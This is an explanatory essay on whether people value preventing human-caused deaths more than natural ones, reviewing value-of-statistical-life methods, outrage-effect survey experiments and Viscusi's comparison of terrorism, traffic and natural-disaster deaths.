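# Do people value preventing human-caused deaths more than natural deaths, and should they?

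## How do researchers measure what preventing a death is worth to people?

Mortality risk valuation estimates how much money people would give up for a lower chance of dying. Governments use the results to judge whether a flood barrier, a pollution limit or an airport security rule saves enough lives to justify its cost. The usual calculation assigns the same value to preventing a death whatever the cause, but many people seem to care about the cause. In surveys and experiments, they will often pay more to prevent a harm caused by humans than one caused by nature. In a survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, a national sample of Americans weighted terrorism deaths almost twice as heavily as natural-disaster deaths. This extra weight, measured in money or in lives, is called the premium. Economists and philosophers disagree about how reliable it is and whether governments should act on it,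 and much of the disagreement stems from how the estimates were produced. The answer affects spending on disasters, industrial accidents, terrorism and, more recently, the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### From a small risk to a statistical life

A safety policy, such as a stricter limit on a carcinogen, usually lowers the risk of death slightly for many people, and nobody can say afterwards who would have died without it. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency therefore add up these small reductions and count the total in statistical lives (EPA 2024). If 100,000 people each face a risk of death that is lower by 1 in 100,000, the expected number of deaths falls by one, which counts as one statistical life.

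Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up for such a reduction. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is that amount divided by the size of the reduction. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, take the case of someone who would pay $60 to cut this year's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000:

VSL = $60 ÷ (1/100,000) = $6,000,000

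Adding up what everyone would pay gives the same figure. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 for a reduction in risk that is expected to prevent one death among them, they would together pay $6 million.

The $6 million is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, not the worth of a person. Robinson and colleagues blame the phrase "value of life" for much of the controversy about it. The woman's $60 payment doesn't show what she would pay to escape certain death (probably everything she has) or what sum she would accept in return for dying (there may be none). The rate also doesn't apply to large risks, and Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) give two reasons in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*. Paying for a large reduction uses up so much of a person's budget that she will pay less for each further reduction. And a person who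 already faces a high chance of dying has little reason to save, so she will pay more for the same reduction. In Russian roulette, for example, it makes sense to pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one.

VSL also rises with income, which a measure of human worth should not do. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), from an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries, draws on more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies. Its mean values range from about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries to $7.1–8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. People in poorer countries have less to spend on everything, including safety.

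### Wages, purchases and survey answers

Economists base some estimates on people's real choices, a method called revealed preference. In wage studies, they compare the pay of workers whose jobs carry different risks of death, controlling for education, nonfatal injuries and other factors. If workers who face an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death earn $700 a year more than otherwise similar workers, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $7 million. Economists also look at what people spend on helmets, safer cars or homes in cleaner neighbourhoods.

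The main advantage of wage studies is that they use decisions involving real money. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* notes that they cover only people of working age, mostly concern sudden accidental death, and may not separate the actual risk from the risk that workers perceive. A worse problem for measuring any premium on preventing human-caused deaths is that hardly anyone chooses between a job with a risk of terrorism and an equally deadly job with a risk of earthquakes, so wages provide almost no evidence of how people value the difference.

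Researchers can also use surveys to measure stated preferences. In contingent valuation, they describe a risk reduction and ask respondents what they would pay for it, or whether they would vote for it at a given cost. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between programmes that differ in cost, lives saved, cause of death and other features, and researchers infer the value of each feature from those choices. With either method, researchers can describe the same number of deaths and the same remedy to two groups and change only the cause, a comparison that markets do not provide.

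Evidence on how people's perceptions of a risk affect the value they put on reducing it comes almost entirely from surveys. Robinson and colleagues collected 15 studies on the subject, and all 15 used stated preferences. According to the OECD, American agencies have historically based their standard value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly on market behaviour. An American analyst who raised that figure for human-caused deaths would therefore be multiplying a labour-market estimate by a ratio from surveys.

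### Trading one kind of death for another

In some surveys, respondents trade one risk for another instead of trading risk for money. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) developed this method, called the risk-risk trade-off, in *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*. They recruited 389 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, and had each choose between two places to live. Area A might have 75 cases of chronic bronchitis and 15 car deaths per 100,000 people, while Area B might have 55 cases and 19 deaths. When a shopper preferred B, a computer program raised B's bronchitis risk step by step until the shopper had no preference.

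Suppose she reaches that point at 65 cases. She is then willing to accept 4 more car deaths per 100,000 to avoid 10 more cases of bronchitis, so the trade-off rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. In terms of utility, the economist's measure of how good an outcome is for someone:

rate = (loss of utility from bronchitis) ÷ (loss of utility from death)

A case of bronchitis is 0.4 times as bad for her as dying. The median in the study was 0.32.

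The same arithmetic can compare two kinds of death. If someone is indifferent between preventing 100 flood deaths and preventing 50 terrorism deaths, she values preventing a terrorism death twice as much as preventing a flood death. Someone who thinks the cause of death doesn't matter should give a ratio of exactly 1, so any other ratio directly measures how much the cause matters to the person giving it.

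Viscusi and colleagues had several reasons to expect better answers from asking people to trade one risk against another, though they did not formally test these reasons. Some people refuse to name any sum for which they would accept a higher risk of serious illness. Comparing two risks avoids asking for a sum, and the answer does not depend on how much money the respondent has. The shoppers also seemed to understand the task. More than four-fifths passed an initial check in which one area had lower levels of both risks, and fewer than 1% failed after further explanation.

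I would not treat the method as a cure for the problems of surveys, however.

In the same study's questions about money, the median values were $457,000 for a case of bronchitis and $2.29 million for a car death, a ratio of 0.20 instead of 0.32. Viscusi and colleagues judged their results consistent, and medians from different questions need not produce the same ratio, but a weight in lives and a ratio of dollar amounts are not interchangeable.

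The way researchers average the answers can also distort the result. If one respondent counts a terrorism death as four flood deaths and another counts it as a quarter of one, the arithmetic mean is about 2.1, which looks like a large premium on preventing terrorism deaths. The geometric mean, which treats the two answers as equal and opposite, is 1. Respondents who dislike the exercise may also refuse to move from an equal starting point, and the analyst then records a ratio of 1, as if they had weighed the two kinds of death and judged them equal.

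### How far to trust the answers

People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled 131 studies relevant to this gap. On average, people stated almost twice what they paid, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), a summary for Ohio State University. An earlier study, *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35 across 28 studies, with a long tail of much larger overstatements. Such a tail pulls the average well above the median, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

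Overstated answers distort the premium on preventing human-caused deaths only if people overstate more for one cause than the other. If they double every answer, the ratio between human-caused and natural harms stays the same. But if anger at a culprit makes them exaggerate more, part of the premium is an artefact, and surveys let people express anger without paying anything. Some remedies for overstatement work well. Crane reports that asking respondents how certain they were reduced it by 99%, stressing that their answers mattered reduced it by 95%, and warning them about exaggeration reduced it by 41%.

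A more awkward weakness is scope insensitivity, where people state much the same WTP whatever the number of lives or the size of the risk. For small risks, WTP should be nearly proportional to the reduction. Someone who would pay $60 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 should pay close to $300 for a cut of 5 in 100,000. If she still says $60, her VSL drops from $6 million to $1.2 million only because the researcher asked about a larger cut. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of 405 VSL estimates showed even weak sensitivity, meaning that WTP had some statistical relation to the size of the reduction. The estimates came from *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions from Environmental, Transport, and Health Policies* (Lindhjem, Navrud and colleagues, 2011), which found that the size of the risk change was one of the two most important explanations for differences in VSL, although in theory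 it should make no difference.

Researchers can't safely convert a premium in dollars into a premium in lives. Suppose people offer $60 to prevent ten flood deaths and $90 to prevent ten deaths from a chemical leak. If they would also offer $60 to prevent fifty flood deaths, the size of their offer doesn't depend on the number of deaths, so we can't conclude that they value preventing one leak death as much as preventing one and a half flood deaths.

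The same survey answers can produce different estimates of willingness to pay (WTP), depending on the statistical method. Contingent valuation surveys commonly ask each respondent a single yes-or-no question about paying a randomly chosen amount, so researchers learn only whether that person's WTP is above or below that amount. They use a statistical estimator to infer the rest. The Turnbull estimator makes the most cautious assumption. It treats people whose WTP falls between two tested amounts, such as $20 and $25, as willing to pay only the lower one, and people who accept the highest amount as willing to pay no more than that. Other estimators fit a curve to the answers and may extend it past the highest amount anyone was asked about.

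Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, applied six estimators of willingness to pay to 120 data sets from 51 studies. On a tidy textbook example, all six gave between $18 and $21. On the real data, the Turnbull estimator averaged 332 and two others averaged more than 1,000. The data sets mix currencies, so only the relative sizes of these averages are meaningful. The researchers then tested 52 differences that theory predicts, such as higher willingness to pay for a larger risk reduction. The share of differences that were statistically significant at the 10% level was 60% with the Turnbull estimator, 73% with a related estimator, and 35% to 38% with three curve-fitting estimators.

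Contingent valuation can still be useful, and Whitehead and colleagues say explicitly that their tests do not settle whether it is valid. Larger samples reduce the problem. But an experiment that asks one group about a human-caused harm and another about a natural one has the same structure as those 52 tests. If it relies on a single yes-or-no question, a premium that appears under only one estimator deserves little confidence.

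### Paying more, weighing more, spending more

People discussing the premium often conflate three claims: that people would pay more to prevent human-caused deaths, that they give those deaths more weight, and that governments spend more to prevent them. Each claim needs its own evidence. Of the 15 studies that Robinson and colleagues collected, seven asked respondents how much they would pay, which tests the first claim, and eight asked them to trade one risk against another, which tests the second.

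People may pay more to prevent some deaths without thinking those deaths are worse. They may want to right a wrong or stop a company from getting away with one, and economists call the resulting increase in willingness to pay the outrage effect. Conversely, a respondent who considers deaths from a chemical leak especially terrible may offer nothing to prevent them because they think the company should pay.

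Whose risk is at stake also matters. Twelve of the 15 studies dealt with how people perceive different risks. Six of those concerned risks to the respondent or the household, one concerned the community and five concerned public policies. People may be reporting fear when they think about their own death and a view about justice when they think about a national programme.

Government spending provides another kind of evidence because, as the OECD points out, a policy that affects the risk of death puts an implicit value on preventing deaths, even if no official writes one down. A programme that costs $30 million and should prevent three deaths implies a value of at least $10 million per death, if preventing deaths is its only purpose. Usually there are other purposes. Security rules may also protect property, keep businesses open and reduce public fear, so attributing the whole cost to preventing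 deaths makes the implied value of a life look too high. Officials may also have overestimated the threat. High spending on preventing terrorism therefore does not by itself show that officials or voters value preventing deaths from terrorism more than other deaths.

### What counts as human-caused

"Human-caused" deaths result from very different kinds of conduct, and a premium on preventing deaths from one kind may not apply to the others. Four categories are enough for most purposes.

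| Cause | What people did | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | No act or neglect played a substantial part | Lightning kills a hiker |
| Accidental | Human activity caused the death despite reasonable care | A hidden metal flaw brings down a well-maintained aircraft |
| Negligent | Someone failed to take the care they owed to others | Workers die in a factory fire behind locked exits |
| Intentional | Someone set out to kill or injure | A bomb explodes in a station |

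Many deaths don't fit neatly into any of these categories. When a storm breaks a levee and drowns the people behind it, the rain is natural, but the deaths are largely due to negligence if officials ignored years of warnings from engineers that the levee was weak. If the levee met a sensible standard and the storm was bigger than anyone could reasonably have planned for, the deaths are much closer to natural. Earthquake deaths are similarly hard to classify where builders ignored the safety code. The classification depends on the part people played in the deaths, which is hard to tell from the name of the hazard.

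In the largest body of evidence, the OECD found that, apart from cancer, the type of mortality risk had no significant effect on the value of a statistical life (VSL). This doesn't rule out a premium for preventing human-caused deaths, because comparisons across separate studies, with different respondents and methods, could easily miss an effect of blame.

Comparing terrorism with floods doesn't isolate the effect of human cause, because the two risks differ in several ways. Terrorism is intentional, but Robinson and colleagues note that people may also dread it more and see it as more ambiguous and less controllable than the everyday risks behind most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL). A cleaner experiment would use a levee failure. Researchers can describe the same flood and number of deaths to everyone, but tell only half of them that an inspector had falsified the safety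 report.

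## Do people pay more to prevent a harm when humans cause it?

People usually offer more to prevent a harm when humans cause it, from a few per cent more to three times as much, but in some experiments they offer the same or less. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the cause of the harm. Most of these concern wild animals. People who offer money to save a seal are hardly ever safer for it, so fear for themselves can't explain why they offer more when humans cause the harm.

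### Headlines in a science museum

Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asked people how much they would pay to prevent or repair threats to public health and the environment, which were described as caused by either humans or nature. Across the 16 issues studied, people offered significantly more overall when the cause was human, though the difference was not large. For example, they offered more to save seabirds from oil spills than from a new epidemic disease. Respondents also expected to be more upset by news of a human-caused problem, which is why the researchers coined the term "outrage effect".

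Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, repeated part of the experiment at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. They paid 1,441 visitors $2 each and gave them short questionnaires of newspaper-style headlines, most of them paired with a one-sentence remedy. About half the visitors said how much they would contribute to each remedy through a voluntary entry on their tax form. The rest rated the problems or the remedies on simple scales.

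For three of the issues, some visitors read about a human cause and others about a natural one. The remedy stayed the same.

| Threat | Natural cause | Average offer | Human cause | Average offer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer among farm workers | Sun exposure | $11.40 | Pesticides | $12.97 | 1.14 |
| Loss of Mediterranean dolphins | A new virus | $6.35 | Pollution | $18.85 | 2.97 |
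| Loss of Australian mammals | Predators | $8.35 | Hunters | $8.49 | 1.02 |

Human causation had a statistically significant effect on offers, but nearly all of it came from the dolphins. Averaged over the three issues, a human cause raised offers by 54%, but only by 9% without the dolphins. The share of visitors who offered anything rose more evenly, by 10 percentage points for skin cancer, 24 for dolphins and 9 for Australian mammals. Ratings of political support for the remedies also rose on all three issues, but not by enough to rule out chance.

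The dolphin result may reflect beliefs about the size of the harm and what can be done about it, and have little to do with blame. Neither headline gave a number of deaths, and a reader could reasonably expect pollution to keep killing dolphins for decades after a virus had died out. A reader might also think that an international fund can do more about pollution than about a virus. Telling people that the harms are equal may not help, because they may not believe it. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* cites evidence that most Americans do not believe researchers who tell them that a natural and an artificial product are identical. Some of the apparent premium on preventing human-caused harm may therefore come from a belief that the harm is larger.

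The way Kahneman and Ritov assigned the headlines also affected the result. In the 1993 study, the same people answered about both kinds of cause. In the museum, different people answered about each kind, and the effect seemed smaller. People who see both versions are more likely to notice the cause, but they can also notice that the harm is the same and offer equal amounts. The wider gap in the 1993 study suggests that many people think the cause should matter, although some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

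### Prices or expressions of feeling

Kahneman and Ritov argued that the dollar amounts are not prices, and they did not conclude that preventing a human-caused harm is worth more to people.

Economists who use contingent valuation assume that a respondent treats a public programme like a purchase, weighing the money she would give up against the protection the dolphins would gain. Kahneman and Ritov thought she behaves more like a donor to a good cause. She hears about a problem and picks a dollar amount to match how strongly she feels about it. Problems caused by humans upset her more, so she names a larger amount for them. On this view, the $18.85 for dolphins is like a rating of how strongly respondents felt about the problem.

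Different groups of visitors ranked all 37 issues in the study. The ranking by average offer closely matched the ranking by political support for government action, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation with ratings of importance was 0.76, even though the visitors who rated importance saw only the problem, not a remedy.

These correlations don't settle the matter, because an ordinary buyer would also pay more for things she considers important. The answers that don't look like prices are more informative. Average offers ranged only from $2.24, for restoring Spanish moss to trees in the American South, to $23.96, for saving the South American rain forest. Visitors also offered more to fight a rise in bone marrow cancer among young people ($17.35) than a rise in the same cancer with no age specified ($12.80), even though the general problem includes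 the young.

Direct choices could also contradict the offers. Kahneman and Ritov asked some visitors to choose between medical checkups for farm workers at risk of skin cancer from the sun and safe breeding areas for Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out. These visitors chose the checkups by 72 to 31. Among visitors who instead stated an amount for each, 33 offered more for the checkups, 36 offered more for the mammals and 43 offered the same. Kahneman and Ritov attributed such reversals to the extra weight that human health gets in a direct choice. The result is a reason for caution about using the premium to set priorities, because visitors offered about as much to address a human-caused loss of animals as a natural illness in people, even though those who chose directly favored helping the people.

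Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, turned the argument into a simple model. Any answer about a public problem, whether in dollars or on a rating scale, has three parts:

answer = shared feeling about the problem + effect of the particular question + random error

Different questions produce similar rankings of problems because a shared feeling accounts for most of the differences in how people respond to them. The same pattern appeared in an experiment on punitive damages, the extra sums that American juries can make a defendant pay as punishment. The 899 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about firms whose products had injured someone. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, another rated how severely it deserved punishment, and a third set the damages in dollars. The rankings of the cases by outrage and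 by dollars had a correlation of 0.80.

Participants in that experiment were equally outraged whether the injury was mild or severe. If outrage works the same way in surveys about public programmes, people may add a roughly fixed sum when humans are to blame, however many lives are at stake. Suppose someone would pay $20 to prevent a small natural disaster and $200 to prevent a much larger one, and would pay $10 more in each case if a company caused the disaster. Her premium is 50% for the small disaster and 5% for the large one, so a percentage measured for one cannot safely be applied to the other. This is an extrapolation, and the damages that participants set did rise with the severity of the injury.

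Defenders of contingent valuation can object that a headline and one line about a remedy are a poor substitute for a full survey, in which an entire interview may cover a single programme. Kahneman and Ritov accepted that their results might not apply to full surveys, and gave the surveys they had not tested the Scottish verdict of "not proven". Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade later cited a study in which 190 people completed five surveys of realistic length. The rankings by dollars and by ratings again agreed well, though high correlations are easier to get with five topics than with 37.

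### Seals in the Wadden Sea

Dutch and American economists tested the outrage effect on a more representative group, a Tilburg University panel of more than 2,000 Dutch households. Two of them, Erwin Bulte and Aart de Zeeuw, described the experiment in ESB's *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?* ("How much is the seal worth to us?"), a 2002 article for Dutch economists. Respondents read about the seals of the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal sea, and one of three threats to them: a virus, climate change (mainly through rising sea levels), or drilling for oil and gas. Each respondent then accepted or refused a single price, between 10 and 120 guilders, for preventing that threat.

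The researchers also varied how seriously respondents had to take the payment. Some answered a purely hypothetical question. Others were first reminded to imagine that they could no longer spend the money on anything else, a technique called cheap talk. The rest were warned that the results might lead to new policy and possibly higher taxes. Combining the three threats with these three ways of asking produced nine groups of respondents.

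People were willing to pay 34 guilders more (about €15) to protect the seals from climate change than from the virus, and 68 guilders more (about €31) to protect them from drilling. Offers were about 40 guilders higher when the question was purely hypothetical than when it came with a reminder or the prospect of a tax, and it made no difference which of those two the researchers used.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Each person answered only one yes-or-no question, so the amounts depend on the statistical method, as Whitehead and colleagues showed for such surveys in general. A premium of 68 guilders is also large when the highest price anyone was asked about was 120. If people were mainly venting their anger, we might expect the premium to shrink once they had a tax in mind. ESB's article doesn't report whether it did, because it gives only one figure for each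 cause, combining the different ways the question was asked.

Unlike Kahneman's group, Bulte and de Zeeuw took the answers as evidence that people care about causes, and said economists should include causes in their models of what people value. In their view, a seal has no single value, because its value depends on what threatens it. A preference about causes is not irrational in itself. Someone can coherently want more seals and also be willing to pay to stop companies from killing them. The narrow range of offers and the reversals in direct choices are stronger grounds than this preference for doubting that the amounts are prices.

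The same team also found evidence against a general premium. In *Do causes of environmental problems affect Hicksian equivalent surplus?*, Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2004) asked Dutch respondents how much compensation they would demand to go without an environmental improvement, rather than how much they would pay for it. The cause of the harm made no significant difference to the amount.

If people valued protection from human-caused harm more highly, they should both pay more to get it and demand more to go without it. A premium that appears only in payments fits Kahneman and Ritov's view better, since people can take a stand by contributing but not by accepting compensation. Other explanations are possible, though. A nonsignificant result for compensation does not show that the effect is zero, and people may find a question about compensation harder to answer.

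### Whose fault it is, and who should pay

In the final publication on the seals, *The effect of varying the causes of environmental problems on stated WTP*, Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2005) reported an outrage effect but no support for the idea that "moral responsibility" matters. These findings seem contradictory, since an outrage effect means that people would pay more because humans are to blame.

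*Seeing red, but acting green?* (Shreedhar and Mourato, 2018) distinguishes outrage, a response to humans having done the damage, from responsibility, the part respondents feel they played in it themselves. Nearly everyone contributes to climate change by driving a car or heating a home, but only a few companies drill for gas. If people paid mainly out of guilt, the Dutch respondents should have offered more for climate change than for drilling, but they offered less. They seem to have reacted more strongly to a wrong by someone else, especially one committed for profit. The comparison is imperfect because ESB's article lists the Dutch government among those who gain from the drilling, and taxpayers arguably share in that gain.

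People may also offer less when they think the culprit should pay. *The Role of Cultural Worldviews in Willingness to Pay for Environmental Policy* (Hindsley and Morgan, 2020) reports that Walker and colleagues (1999) found that people would pay less for a public good when humans had created the need for it than when nature had, which is the opposite of the outrage effect.

The museum study may show the same reluctance. Visitors rated accidents with toxic chemicals as the most important of the 37 problems, but only 43% offered any money, which put the issue 30th by share of contributors. Those who did contribute gave generously relative to what they gave to other causes. Kahneman and Ritov suspected that many refusals were protests from people who cared about the problem but did not think taxpayers should have to solve it, though they could not check this.

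A survey can show a premium, no difference or a discount depending on whether anger or this reluctance is stronger, even if every respondent thinks the human-caused harm is worse. Risk-risk trade-offs avoid this problem because they involve no payment.

The amount people offer also varies between human causes. Hindsley and Morgan surveyed 470 divers about paying a higher fishing licence fee to fund artificial reefs in the Florida Keys, where natural coral has declined. Some divers read that treated sewage from the coast had caused the decline, and others read that warming seas due to climate change had. Those who read about climate change offered more on average. In the Dutch study, a local industrial threat had attracted more money than climate change, so people don't always pay more when the cause is local. Differences in the expected damage may again explain part of the result. Florida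 had already passed a law to ban the sewage pipes by 2025, so a diver who knew this could reasonably have considered sewage the smaller long-term problem. Since both threats come from humans, the survey can't show whether people pay more for human causes than for natural ones.

### Donations of real money

All of these experiments used hypothetical payments. Shreedhar and Mourato let people donate real money in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. Each of the 377 participants watched a short film about bats, lions or the savanna where both live, and then divided £25 between themselves and a wildlife charity. The researchers carried out the decision of one randomly chosen person in each session of 5 to 20 people. Some of the films added one photograph and one line of narration about illegal hunting and poaching.

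That addition raised donations by about £2, compared with an overall average of £8.51. Participants were no more likely to donate, but those who did gave more. Among the museum visitors, a human cause had also increased the number of people willing to give. The increase in London was £3.18 among participants who had donated to charities before. In a separate group of 177 people who watched the same films and only reported their emotions, the version with hunting produced more anger and sadness.

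The experiment shows that people will give up real money in response to a human cause, but two things weaken it as a test of the premium. First, the other films gave no cause at all, rather than a natural one such as disease, so part of the increase may come from hearing any vivid explanation of why the animals are dying. Second, a third group watched the films with hunting and were also offered public recognition for their donations, and they did not donate significantly more than people who had seen no cause. Shreedhar and Mourato suggest that the offer of recognition may have discouraged generosity, but the effect of the human cause may also be fragile.

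### When the victims are people

Most of the payment experiments concern animals or the environment, and very few concern human deaths, so the results may not transfer. The premium could be smaller than for seals if people feel that a human life deserves the same protection whatever threatens it, or larger if they are angrier when a careless company's victim is a person. The closest comparison in the museum study is a question about illness among farm workers, for which the remedy was a medical checkup. People offered an average of $1.57, or 14%, more when the cause was pesticides instead of the sun.

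A psychology experiment asked about deaths, but not about money. In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) gave 185 people, mostly American students, ten pairs of misfortunes and asked which in each pair they would prefer if one had to happen. Both misfortunes in a pair had the same outcome, but one had a natural cause and the other an artificial one. More people preferred the natural version in all ten pairs. For electrical burns, 86 preferred lightning and 28 the power line, although most found the lightning scarier. Across the ten pairs, 97 of the 185 people individually showed a statistically significant preference for natural causes, and nobody showed one for artificial causes.

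One pair concerned the deaths of 30 elderly people, either from a natural cause (a heat wave) or an artificial one (carbon monoxide poisoning). More than two-thirds of participants (124) said the carbon monoxide deaths were worse, while 16 said the heat wave deaths were worse and 42 said the two were equal.

But "artificial" is a broader category than "human-caused". Other pairs compared a meal at an organic restaurant with fast food, and inherited lung cancer with lung cancer from smoking, and neither contrast isolates wrongdoing by someone else. Carbon monoxide also suggests a faulty appliance and a death that someone could have prevented, so participants may have been judging negligence. The answers also don't show how much worse participants thought the carbon monoxide deaths were, because Rudski and colleagues did not ask how many heat wave deaths people would accept to prevent the 30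 from carbon monoxide.

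## How do people weigh deaths from terrorism against deaths from natural disasters?

Americans in Viscusi's national survey gave almost twice as much weight to preventing a terrorism death as to preventing a natural-disaster death. But they gave terrorism deaths no more weight than traffic deaths, so the gap may come from a low weight on disaster deaths rather than a high weight on terrorism deaths.

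In a survey published in 2009, Viscusi asked how many deaths of one kind people would trade for deaths of another, which the lightning experiment had not covered. Robinson and colleagues put the number of responses at 1,108. Respondents chose between two policies that cost the same, one that would prevent some number of deaths from terrorist attacks and one that would prevent some number of traffic deaths. A parallel set of questions replaced terrorism with natural disasters. Viscusi compared terrorism with natural disasters only indirectly, by measuring each against traffic deaths.

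Comparing numbers of deaths spares people from thinking about tiny probabilities. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) point out in *National Survey Evidence on Disasters and Relief* that even if the attacks of September 11, 2001 happened every year, a random American's annual risk of dying in one would be below 1 in 100,000. Few people can say how such a risk differs from one of 1 in 10 million.

Their paper covers questions about government aid that appear to come from the same April 2006 survey. Respondents read that just under 40,000 people die in traffic accidents each year, or about 100 a day. They also read that natural disasters kill over 100 people in an average year, that Hurricane Katrina killed over 1,000, and that the September 11 attacks killed 2,976. After each fact, they rated their own risk as below average, average or above average.

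Respondents read reminders of both an ordinary year of disasters and an extreme one, but the only terrorism they read about was the deadliest attack in American history. Robinson and colleagues doubted that the results would have been the same if the survey had covered a broader range of terrorism. However, Katrina had struck less than eight months before the survey, so disasters were probably fresh in people's minds too.

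### From choices to weights

A single choice reveals only which policy someone preferred. To turn many choices into weights, Viscusi used a standard statistical model called conditional logit. In its simplest form, each policy gets a score, which is the number of deaths it prevents multiplied by a weight for that kind of death:

score = weight per death × deaths prevented

The higher one policy's score is relative to the other's, the more likely people are to choose it:

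probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The analyst then finds the weights, known as coefficients, that best fit the choices people made. A coefficient means little on its own, but the ratio of two coefficients is a rate of exchange. People should split evenly between two policies when the scores are equal:

terrorism coefficient × terrorism deaths = traffic coefficient × traffic deaths

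One version of Viscusi's model has coefficients of 0.0095 per traffic death prevented, 0.0059 per disaster death and 0.0094 per terrorism death. It predicts that about 59% of people would choose a policy that prevents 100 traffic deaths over one that prevents 100 disaster deaths. To split people evenly against the same traffic policy, a disaster policy would have to prevent 161 deaths and a terrorism policy 101.

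Dividing the terrorism coefficient by the disaster coefficient gives 1.6, well short of "almost two", because Viscusi built this version as a consistency check. To test whether people who had a reason to care more about a risk gave it more weight, he added a term for each kind of death. The terms were how often respondents wore a seatbelt, whether they had experienced a hurricane, and whether they thought the government should compensate future victims of terrorism. All three raised the weight, as expected, although the evidence for seatbelts was weaker.

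Because the model includes these terms, 0.0094 is the weight on terrorism deaths only among people who opposed compensation for victims, and 0.0059 is the weight on disaster deaths only among people who had never experienced a hurricane. The terrorism weight was 0.0025 higher among people who supported compensation, and the disaster weight was 0.0022 higher among people who had experienced a hurricane. The ratio of the two weights therefore depends on both compensation views and hurricane experience, which gives four groups with different ratios.

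| Respondent | Terrorism weight | Disaster weight | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes compensation, no hurricane | 0.0094 | 0.0059 | 1.6 |
| Opposes compensation, hurricane | 0.0094 | 0.0081 | 1.2 |
| Supports compensation, no hurricane | 0.0119 | 0.0059 | 2.0 |
| Supports compensation, hurricane | 0.0119 | 0.0081 | 1.5 |

In the aid survey, 77% of respondents supported compensation and 26% had experienced a hurricane, so at least half belong to the group with a ratio of 2.0 and fewer than a quarter to the group with a ratio of 1.6. Averaging the weights using these shares gives about 0.0113 for terrorism and 0.0065 for disasters, a ratio of 1.75. This still differs from the headline figure, but Viscusi left the compensation term out of his other models, so there is no reason to expect an exact match.

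The data clearly support a ratio above 1, but its size is less certain than a phrase like "almost twice" suggests. For the group with a ratio of 1.6, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.0, if errors in the two coefficients are unrelated.

### A premium on terrorism or a discount on disasters

Respondents in this survey gave a terrorism death about the same weight as a traffic death, and a disaster death about half as much. This is odd if people give special weight to deliberate killing, because they should then give terrorism deaths more weight than traffic deaths, which are rarely intentional.

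People may give extra weight to all human-caused deaths, including those from speeding and drunk driving, without caring much whether anyone intended them. Or they may give terrorism and traffic deaths ordinary weight and deaths from natural disasters less. Viscusi's three categories can't separate these explanations, because disasters were the only natural cause. Adding deaths from a natural illness would have helped. If people had weighed those the same as traffic deaths, the lower weight would be specific to disasters. If they had given them half the weight of traffic deaths, extra weight for all human-caused deaths would be a more plausible explanation.

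The survey therefore only weakly supports the suggestion by Robinson and colleagues, in work for US homeland security officials, that the VSL for terrorism might be as much as double the usual figure. The usual figure comes mainly from workplace accidents, and the most common fatal workplace accidents are transport accidents. If terrorism deaths weigh the same as traffic deaths, the obvious conclusion is that the figure needs no adjustment for terrorism. Robinson and colleagues acknowledged this reading of Viscusi's result, and were puzzled that other surveys had found higher ratios for some risks that seem less frightening than terrorism, such as air pollution. Some surveys of rail and nuclear accidents have found much higher ratios.

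The equal weights are also surprising given Viscusi's earlier work. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, argued that road deaths differ from terrorism deaths because drivers accept some risk in exchange for mobility, whereas potential victims of terrorism get nothing in return. On that argument, people should give terrorism deaths more weight than traffic deaths. They may do so when they think about other people, but may also give traffic deaths extra weight because they worry more about dying on the road themselves.

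Preventing 100 deaths in a country of 300 million lowers the average person's risk by 1 in 3 million, whatever the cause. So the fact that traffic kills far more Americans than terrorism doesn't by itself give anyone a selfish reason to prevent 100 traffic deaths rather than 100 terrorism deaths. A selfish respondent would care how much of the reduction in risk goes to people like her.

Deaths from natural disasters cluster in a few places. Using state records, Viscusi and Zeckhauser calculated how small a share of the population accounts for half the deaths from each hazard. The figure was 1% for earthquakes, 9% for tornadoes, 14% for hurricanes and 22% for floods, compared with 35% for traffic accidents. Someone in Minnesota gains almost nothing from a policy that prevents 100 hurricane deaths. Respondents seemed to roughly understand this, since 59% rated their own risk from natural disasters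 as below average, compared with 51% for terrorism and 44% for traffic. Many people could therefore have given disaster deaths less weight even if they didn't care whether nature or humans caused them.

Viscusi found that the gap remained after he accounted for differences in risk beliefs. According to a summary by Vanderbilt Law School, where he teaches, even people with little risk from terrorism put a much higher value on preventing terrorism deaths than on preventing disaster deaths. This makes pure self-interest an unlikely explanation. But people rated their risk on a scale with only three steps, so someone in Minnesota with virtually no hurricane risk would give the same answer as someone in inland Texas whose risk was slightly below average. A correction based on such ratings could fail to remove all of the effect of self-interest.

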